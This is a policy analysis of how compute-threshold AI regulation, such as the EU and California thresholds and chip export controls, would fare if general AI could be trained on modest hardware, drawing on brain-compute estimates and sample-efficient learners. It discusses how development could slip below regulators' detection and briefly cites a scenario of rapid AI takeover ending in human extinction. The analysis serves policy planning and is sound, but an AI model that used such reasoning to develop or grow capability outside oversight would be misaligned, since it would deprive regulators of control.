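# How compute-based AI policy would fare if general AI could be learned on little compute

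## Why AI policy watches computing power, and what the small-compute scenario changes

Much of the law and policy on advanced artificial intelligence relies on tracking computing power. The European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, California sets a similar threshold at 10^26, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. These measures focus on computing power because, since roughly 2010, the most capable general AI systems have usually taken the most computation to build, and computation on that scale needs machinery that is expensive and hard to hide.

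Some researchers expect general AI, meaning a system able to learn and do most of the intellectual work that people do, to come from agents that learn continually from their own experience. If such agents also needed little data and computation, a small team could build one without using enough computing power to draw regulators' attention. This is a hypothesis. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are language models from heavily funded laboratories, and nobody has built a general system that learns continually from its own experience. The effects on policy are therefore conditional, but they are worth working out before such a system exists.

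### Training compute

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation it does. Regulators who set thresholds mean the amount. They measure it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP per second does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Its successor, the H100, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. At 40 percent of it, one H100 does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or one H100-year. A legal threshold of 10^26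 FLOP is roughly 8,000 H100-years.

The total for a language model depends on two things, how big the model is and how much text it learns from. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

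where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about 2N operations, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, which makes 6N per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

After training, the developer normally freezes the parameters. Running the model (inference) involves no corrections, so each token takes only about 2N operations. The model in the example would have to process 30 trillion tokens before running it had used as much computation as training it. Popular models do reach totals like that, and inference now takes up most AI computation. But a single copy needs little hardware, perhaps a few dozen chips according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues,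 2024). The paper concludes that since anyone who obtains a copy can run it almost anywhere, regulators will never find every use of a dangerous model and should also intervene earlier, while a developer is still making it.

Why has more training compute tended to mean a better model? The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues quote a widely used form:

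loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

No model can achieve a loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but by less and less. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. A developer can therefore lower the loss by increasing N and D together, and the 6ND formula gives the amount of computation this takes.

A model's abilities do not improve as smoothly as its loss, however. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Whatever the cause, developers found that spending more on compute produced better models, so they spent more. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable systems doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold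 in 13 years. Computation per dollar doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips.

Compute is still a rough guide to risk. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, though each correlation is loose. They defend compute thresholds only as an easy first filter for picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

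### Four reasons to govern through compute

Data, algorithms and talented people also matter to AI, so compute's link with capability does not by itself explain why policy should target compute. Sastry and colleagues give four practical reasons for targeting it.

Large-scale compute is easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which programs run inside. A regulator needs the owner's cooperation to find that out.

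A government or a supplier can also withhold compute, because only one user at a time can occupy a chip's capacity and whoever holds the chip can shut it off. But anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

The third reason is that compute is easy to count. An inspector can tally the chips in a building and look up their speed, but has no similar way to measure the skill of a research team.

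Finally, very few companies make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues were writing, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could make. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. A government with influence over these companies can therefore affect the world's supply of AI chips.

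These are good reasons, but they all concern large quantities of hardware. An inspector could count a single chip in an office as easily as any other, but wouldn't know to look there. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer-scale hardware out of compute governance to protect privacy and economic freedom. As long as powerful AI needs a data centre, that exemption weakens oversight very little.

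### What the policies take for granted

The policies rest on four assumptions about how developers make advanced AI.

1. Training is a distinct event. It has a beginning and an end, and the end comes before the model goes into use. Heim and Koessler list it as an advantage of thresholds that regulators can have the figure before deployment "because training will be completed at that time".
2. Training needs very large compute. Below some number of FLOP, a general model is unlikely to be capable enough to threaten society at large.
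3. Training runs on specialised chips in large data centres. This is what makes the compute visible, and it gives export controls something to control.
4. Only a few rich companies can do it. Heim and Koessler put the computing bill for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, leaving out staff and experiments. Sastry and colleagues say at least $100 million, and conclude that no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would work at that level.

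The assumptions can fail separately. A learner that never stops training could still fill a data centre, so only the assumption that training is a distinct event would be wrong. Better methods for splitting a training run across many small sites would weaken the assumption about data centres without reducing the total compute. The assumption of very large compute matters most, because if it fails, developers no longer need a large data centre or a large budget.

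Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, acknowledge that it works better when a given ability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They add that technical progress is slowly weakening all three conditions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six every year.

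The usual answer is that last year's abilities take less compute to reproduce, but the newest ones still require the largest training runs, so the most capable models stay with a handful of companies that regulators can find. This is a reasonable answer if progress is steady. It depends, as Sastry and colleagues say, on extra compute continuing to produce extra ability, and on relative ability being the thing to worry about. If a new method instead reached general AI with little compute, a large company might well use it with more hardware and do better still. But the small-compute version would already be able to do most of what people can do, and its dangers would not depend on whether something stronger existed elsewhere. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute would become a less useful measure if something other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks, today's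 dominant approach) took over, but they expect any such shift to be gradual. They may be right, but a regulator who relies on that forecast is counting on having time to adjust.

### The small-compute scenario

In the small-compute scenario, general AI arrives as a continual learner that a small team can train on modest hardware. A continual learner keeps changing its own parameters from experience while in use, with no final training run. "Modest" has no exact boundary, but eight H100 chips running for a year are one example. They would do about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of California's threshold. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per chip per hour, this would cost roughly $126,000, which a start-up or some individuals could afford.

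In this scenario all four assumptions fail together. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats it as an advantage that thresholds spare small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. Here that would be a weakness, because those groups would be building general AI.

The scenario combines three properties that discussions of "efficient" AI tend to conflate. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to learn a skill. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach a given ability. Continual learning is about when a system learns, not how much data or computation it needs to do so.

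A system can learn from little data and still use a lot of computation. Language models that reason at length before they answer are a mild example. A developer can have such a model write out many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe this kind of scaling as a more sample-efficient way to improve than further training. The model gets more out of what it has already learned, with no new data or change to its parameters, but each question takes more computation.

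AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is compute-efficient but lacks the other two properties. According to Sastry and colleagues, it reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. However, it learned from a large archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and it had finished training before anyone used it. It is also narrow, so it does not show that a general system could be trained with as little compute.

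A program can learn from little data and use little compute, yet still fall short of the small-compute scenario. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents a program with no neural network that infers the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. It uses 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle and solves 13 percent of a public test set. That is very little compute, but the score is modest, and the program only solves puzzles rather than continuing to learn about the world as an agent.

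The best example of continual learning without low compute is still only a plan. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence to build a system that discovers everything from its own experience, with no pre-training on human text. Huang and Lin, who work for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, call this system a superlearner in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The company has no product yet, though *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) gives its valuation as $5 billion. It also has a deal to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors on Google Cloud. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this deal supplies the computing scale Silver says the work needs. If Silver succeeds with computing on that scale, the first assumption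 will be in doubt, but the other three will look fairly sound.

Silver is one of several prominent people who expect general AI to come from agents that learn by experience. Another is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," Sutton said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A third is John Carmack, the video-game programmer who founded Keen Technologies, where Sutton and Javed worked until July 2026. They left to start Oak Lab. Sutton's explanation, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, is that Oak Lab agrees with Keen that intelligence comes from "run-time experience" but regards current deep-learning methods as "weak and inefficient".

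People who agree about learning from experience can therefore disagree about the method and how much compute it needs. Sutton's own record shows how loosely learning from experience is connected to low compute. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Sastry and colleagues cite as evidence that compute matters, argues that simple methods able to exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten clever hand-built ones. Oak Lab now says that its algorithms need orders of magnitude less compute than today's approach. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's ultimate goal as a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Nobody has come near that goal. Of the three, Sutton has the programme closest to the small-compute scenario, but his bet that it will need little compute is separate from his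 bet on learning from experience.

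## The brain as evidence that general intelligence may need little compute

The human brain is the main reason to think general intelligence might need little compute. It runs on about 20 watts, keeps learning throughout life, and masters language from far fewer words than a chatbot reads in training. Multiplying an estimate of the brain's FLOP per second by the number of seconds it takes to grow up gives a training total to compare with the legal thresholds. On middling assumptions, the total is well below both thresholds. But the margin of error is very wide, and the calculation assumes that engineers will find a learning method about as good as the brain's.

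### Carlsmith's estimate

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts.

He gives most weight to counting what the brain's parts do. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons across junctions called synapses. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

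synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith assumes the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Many earlier estimates used rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. But according to one study he relies on, an average of 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike. One is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, since that takes a single addition. The upper figure accounts for more complicated chemistry. Multiplying the low values together gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17. He finds it plausible that this range also covers the brain changes that produce learning.

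His other methods serve mostly as checks. One takes a part of the brain whose job engineers can roughly reproduce, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec got 10^14 calculations per second that way in 1988. Another uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, which limits a 20-watt brain to around 2 × 10^22 erasures per second. He discusses a fourth method, based on how much neurons communicate, only briefly. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent.

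An estimate of the brain's compute shows how much is enough for general intelligence, but the true minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build one but not how few would do. The estimate also doesn't help anyone write the software. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

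### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a 2020 draft report on when AI would transform the world. A summary published by the research group Epoch AI describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress. One of her yardsticks, the "lifetime anchor", starts from the computation that a brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the sum is:

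10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A total of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It takes about 80 H100-years, or 700,000 chip-hours, which cost roughly $1.4 million at $2 an hour. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP per second instead of 10^15, the total is 10^23 FLOP, or eight H100-years, at a cost of about $140,000. This is the eight-chip project used as the example of the small-compute scenario.

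| Assumed brain speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 | H100-years | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.8 | $14,000 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 8 | $140,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 80 | $1.4 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 10 times | equal | 8,000 | $140 million |
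| 10^15, with Cotra's extra factor of 1,000 | 10^27 | 100 times | 10 times | 80,000 | $1.4 billion |

Across Carlsmith's range, the cost of one lifetime of training therefore runs from a hobbyist's budget to that of a very large training run. If he is right about 10^15 FLOP/s, an ordinary start-up could afford it. Compute thresholds would still cover such training if the true figure is near 10^17 FLOP/s.

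The last row is closer to what Cotra believed. Her central guess was that artificial learners would be a thousand times less efficient than brains, and even with that adjustment she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her report with anticipating the current AI boom, but finds its headline date, around the 2050s, no longer plausible. Since nearly all of that forecast came from other anchors, its error is little evidence for or against the lifetime anchor.

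### Byrnes and the single graphics card

Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, argues for the low end of the range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed. He defines human level as doing original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He also assumes that engineers have had about three years to improve the method after it becomes widely known.

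The card peaks at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so Byrnes needs an estimate of about 10^14 for the brain. He gets there by lowering Carlsmith's inputs. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because the larger figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded several quantities up. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1, and he is comfortable with one FLOP per spike. Better measurements of the brain could settle at least the synapse count and the spike rate. He then suggests that a program written to do what neurons achieve, without simulating them, might reduce the compute by another factor of 100, though he acknowledges that he offers no justification for that number.

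The discussion so far concerns running a finished system. To extend it to training, Byrnes observes that raising an engineer takes about 20 years, so the upbringing uses only about 20 times as much computation as one year of the adult's work. For AI systems like today's, he cites an estimate that this ratio is several hundred million. If the ratio for future systems were as low as it is for people, anyone who could run such a system could probably also train one.

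*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) claims outright that general intelligence may need little compute. "Foom" is old slang for AI leaping from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or months, and "doom" is the human extinction that might follow. Byrnes expects the leap to come from a new kind of AI based on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks one consumer graphics card would be enough even to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build one, and he thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only slightly.

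### Thirty years of experience in a shorter time

How long training takes depends on the hardware as well as the total FLOP. An RTX 4090 running constantly at peak speed would need about 38 years to do 10^23 FLOP. To finish in one year, a team would need eight H100s on the 10^14 FLOP/s estimate, or 80 on the 10^15 FLOP/s estimate, and would also have to give the learner 30 years of experience in that year.

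More chips speed up training only if the work divides well among them. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes (2021) estimates training speed from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, which was trained with 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the learner would get through about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. But a brain's neurons exchange messages constantly, and sending those messages between chips could slow training. Byrnes replies that most neural connections are short. He calculates that if each of 400 chips handled a small cube of the brain, about a thousandth of the messages would have to pass between chips. He adds that he is not an expert in parallel computing.

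The experience must also arrive faster than real time. Videos, books and simulated worlds can all be sped up, unlike a physical robot, but Byrnes expects a little real-world practice at the end to be enough. Simulating a detailed world also takes computing power, which the lifetime sum leaves out. Alternatively, many copies could learn different things at once and pool the results. Merging what they have learned is much harder than merging files, and people cannot do it, so the brain is no evidence that it would work.

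In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that training would take "many months" on a single GPU, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s do about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in two weeks, which is a twentieth of the brain's lifetime total even at 10^14 FLOP per second. To finish that quickly, the learner would have to use considerably less compute per second than the brain or need much less than 30 years of experience. Byrnes expects both, and points out that people waste a lot of their childhood from an engineer's point of view. But the brain is then no longer the evidence for his estimate, because he is claiming that engineers will do better than the brain.

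### Synapses, chips and memory

Carlsmith's estimate includes computation for a synapse only when it receives a spike. This greatly reduces the total, since each synapse receives one only every one to ten seconds. Today's AI chips are bad at skipping the idle synapses because they usually carry out a multiplication by zero like any other. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and over 30 years it would reach or exceed California's threshold. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem. Some chip designers are trying to skip the zeros, and some brain simulations already compute a synapse only when a spike arrives.

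Byrnes argues, more radically, that nobody should be simulating synapses. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which is vastly slower. He also gives a real example, the Super Nintendo games console of 1990, which ran at about 3 megahertz. An emulator that reproduced it with complete fidelity needed a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but rougher emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

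These examples show that copying a mechanism faithfully can take far more compute than necessary. However, the people who wrote the rough emulators knew what the console was meant to do. Nobody knows that about most of the brain, so any estimate of how much compute a shortcut would save is still a guess.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill 100 terabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about a terabyte per second, so even if the data fit, reading it once would take 100 seconds. Byrnes's case depends on the brain storing far less than a byte per synapse. He compared part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with a language model that holds similar knowledge, and estimated that an adult has learned at most about 10 gigabytes. That is what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every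 second for 25 years.

Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That no longer fits on the card, though two H100s could hold it. He also admitted that he had confused the information a learner ends up with and the capacity it needs while learning. A learner may have to keep track of many weak hypotheses that mostly turn out to be false. Developers can compress a large model after training it, but a continual learner never finishes training. Byrnes stood by his headline probabilities, but this correction matters more for the small-compute scenario than that suggests.

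Jacob Cannell, who has also written about brain-like AI, thinks that training would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of memory, not arithmetic. As Byrnes reports the argument, storing memories more compactly means that using them takes more computation. Byrnes doubts this because GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and yet, by his rough estimate, does about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the brain. His estimate treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought, which is hard to test. If Cannell is right, renting the processors for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but most small teams could not.

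### Evolution's share of the work

A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. If that selection counts as training, a lifetime is only the last stage, and an estimate based on a lifetime alone leaves out most of the compute.

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. (The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, since it has three billion DNA letters at two bits each.) Evolution could have passed on a good learning procedure and a set of goals, but the brain's detailed connections must form during life.

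This is convincing about how much babies inherit. It does not show how hard it was for evolution to find what they inherit, since even a short recipe can take a very long search to find. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asks why the compute needed should be close to that of one lifetime rather than somewhere between one lifetime and all of evolution. Another answers that evolution was a very inefficient search, so the lifetime figure deserves more weight. Both are reasonable starting points, and no experiment so far decides between them.

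The human advantage in data efficiency is better established. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Eyes and ears take in far more than language, but people who are born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra sensory data can't explain how people learn from so few tokens.

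The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, but Patel uses the scaling law to argue that size alone does not explain how it learns from less data. In a model trained with the best balance of size and data, the size term, A/N^α, and the data term, B/D^β, are about equal. In an infinitely large model, the size term would be zero, so the data term could almost double without increasing the loss. With β at about 0.28, its value in the best-known fit, that permits roughly ten times less data. People use something like 100,000 times less. This suggests that they learn in a different way, provided that the formula still holds so far from the models it was fitted to.

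Learning from less data does not necessarily take less compute. If a brain uses 10^24 FLOP while hearing 200 million tokens, it uses 5 × 10^15 FLOP per token. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per token if every parameter is used. The comparison is crude because the brain spends most of its effort on things other than language, but it suggests that brains use a lot of compute per token and need less in total only because they hear so few tokens. An AI system that matched human sample efficiency by using even more compute per token could lose the saving entirely.

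### Why nobody has built one already

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* quotes Cotra's main doubt about the lifetime anchor. Even with her extra factor of 1,000, the anchor implied that companies could probably have trained a transformative system by 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies could afford that, but none had done it.

Evidence since then has strengthened her point. GPT-4, trained mostly in 2022, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the central lifetime figure, but it couldn't learn a new profession on the job as a person can. So a lifetime's worth of compute is not enough with the methods that companies have been using. Byrnes accepts this but says it is beside the point, because nobody can train a system with an undiscovered algorithm. That is a fair reply, but it means the brain estimate can no longer be used to predict when such a system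 will arrive, only how much compute it might need once somebody knows how to build it.

The two also disagree about the factor of 1,000. Cotra based it partly on comparisons between human technology and its natural counterparts, in which the human version tends to cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times more to manufacture. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice. On his figures, ordinary chips would need about 200 kilowatts to do 10^15 FLOP per second, while the brain runs on 20 watts, so the estimate already allows for hardware 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain. He is right about the hardware, but engineers could also start with a worse learning algorithm than the brain's, and the conversion to FLOP does not allow for that. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he names this as the most likely way he could be wrong, since researchers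 might miss some principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale.

Failed experiments would add to the cost. Byrnes thinks one or two full-length training runs might be enough after many small ones, and points out that as far as he knows OpenAI trained the full GPT-3 only once. But OpenAI was enlarging a method that already worked, and could predict the big model's behavior from smaller ones. The inventors of a new kind of learner would have no such guide, and some faults might appear only after years of simulated experience. A hundred failed full-length runs would cost $14 million at 10^14 FLOP per second and $140 million at 10^15. Only the discoverer would have to pay for these failures, since anyone who copies a published method pays for just one run.

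One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would surely have found a far better method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely turn up many years after they first became possible, but he gives a few examples that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, he says, and the missing learning algorithm could be like that. Some people expect language models to find it, which would give the companies with the best AI a head start. Byrnes disagrees, and predicts in the same essay that language models will remain mundane research aids, like search engines.

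A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* makes the most detailed objection. The reader accepts that a better method exists, but argues that early versions would be inefficient and so would first become useful on big clusters. The reader expects that someone with far more hardware would have used the new method to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Regulators who watch data centres would then get some warning.

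Once a brain-like AI did anything that language models could not, Byrnes expects it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get it past human ability. He thinks the brain's method has a simple core, so a version with pieces missing would achieve little and attract little attention. Another reader answers that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably contains many separate improvements, perhaps 20, and engineers might struggle with each. The genome has plenty of room for 20, but neuroscientists can't yet settle the number because they have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do.

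## What sample-efficient learners have shown, and whether a small team could find the method

Several programs learn from very little experience. Some master an old video game in two hours of play, and others solve visual puzzles with a network less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a leading language model. None is general, but they show how much computation it takes to learn from little data, and their history gives some clues about whether a small team could find a learning method as good as the brain's.

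### Atari games in two hours

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the pictures on the screen. It needed about 38 days of play for each game. Researchers later adopted a much tighter limit called Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 decisions per game, or slightly under two hours at normal speed. The human tester whose scores are used for comparison had also practised for about two hours.

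In 2021, Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, the first program to beat the tester on average under this limit. Across 26 games, its mean score was 194 percent of the tester's and its median was 109 percent. EfficientZero learns a model that predicts how the game will respond, and uses it to try out about 50 imagined continuations before each move. As the model improves, the program searches again from positions it has already played, so it learns from the same frame many times. Training took about seven hours per game on four graphics cards.

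BBF (for "Bigger, Better, Faster"), which Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2023, reached a similar level without any planning. It uses a much larger network than DQN and updates it eight times after every decision, while DQN updated once every four decisions. A network trained this heavily on the same few frames tends to get stuck on what it learned early, so BBF partly resets its parameters at regular intervals and retrains on stored frames. Training takes less than half a day on one A100 chip.

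Both programs do far more computation per frame than DQN did. BBF makes 32 times as many updates per decision, each to a bigger network. But it plays only 1/500 as much, so it makes about 800,000 updates in total, against DQN's 12.5 million. So a program that learns from less data can use more computation per frame and still use little in total. Half a day on an A100 is at most about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European Union's threshold.

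That total covers one game. Each copy of the program learns only one game, from scratch, and stops learning once testing begins.

### Tiny networks on visual puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, come closer to measuring general reasoning. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before some change and the other from after it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

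Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has 7 million parameters in two layers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, gave it that year's $50,000 first prize for papers. The model keeps a draft answer and a kind of scratchpad. In each loop it revises the scratchpad six times and then the draft, and it runs up to 16 rounds of three loops each. A puzzle can pass through the same two layers hundreds of times, and this repetition partly substitutes for the extra parameters of a bigger network. The model solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Training took around three days on four H100s, or roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

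Others have since done it for less. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that scored about the same after an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It trains from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 36 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The winning entry in the 2025 competition had scored 24 percent.

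Combining very different methods can also improve results. Case and Danger paired their program, which has no neural network, with the 2025 winner, and the combined system scored 31.5 percent.

These results are impressive for so little computation, but they are very specialised. The Tiny Recursive Model cannot read a sentence or hold a conversation, and it has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle. Vakde points out that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test set also appears in the training set, which helps explain how a network can learn from a thousand examples. Outside benchmarks, training data is rarely guaranteed to cover every concept a task requires. The small models trained from scratch are also well behind the top ARC-AGI-2 score in 2026, which was 91 percent.

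### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, sometimes a mouse click, but no instructions and no stated goal. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. Later levels combine rules from the earlier ones. The score for a level depends on how many actions the program takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

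level score = (human actions / program's actions)^2, up to a maximum of 1.15

A program that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presented this scoring as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. However, Banwait (2026) explains in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that a program can compute for any length of time between actions without losing points. The test therefore measures sample efficiency and provides almost no information about compute efficiency.

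In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) introduce WARC, a 35-million-parameter network that resembles a continual learner. It predicts the next frame of a game and adjusts all its parameters after every move. They first trained it on recordings of other games. They then ran it on recordings of people playing 20 unfamiliar games and tracked how well it predicted the effects of 69 separate rules, such as one that makes a tile rotate whatever lands on it.

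WARC learned to predict four-fifths of the rules reliably, half of them within about 80 occurrences. It managed only one rule in seven with its parameters frozen, and about half without the earlier training, so it needed both the experience of other games and the ability to keep learning. For each move, it does 20 rounds of updates on eight examples each. By the 2N and 6N estimates for running and training a network, learning from a move takes about 480 times as much computation as predicting it. An H100 could still do it in well under a second.

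WARC plays the games poorly. It scored 0.46 out of 100 on the public games, about three times the 0.15 of a simple exploration program, and 0.20 on the hidden ones. Eighty occurrences is also a lot for a rule that a person might grasp after two or three.

The best players are large language models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, described it in March as the only general test of its kind that AI systems had not yet saturated. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games, the hidden set the organisers use for such models, rose from 0.51 percent at launch to 7.78 percent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions and 99.9 percent when it could keep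 its private reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

| System | Reported | Computing used to play | Games | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARC with an exploration program | November 2026 | one GPU, nine hours | hidden competition set | 0.20 |
| Tufa Labs, "The Duck" | June 2026 | one GPU, nine hours | hidden competition set | 1.21 |
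| Banwait's Sarbloh | November 2026 | one GPU, nine hours | hidden competition set | 16.53 |
| Tufa Labs, winning entry | December 2026 | one GPU, nine hours | hidden competition set | 72.56 |
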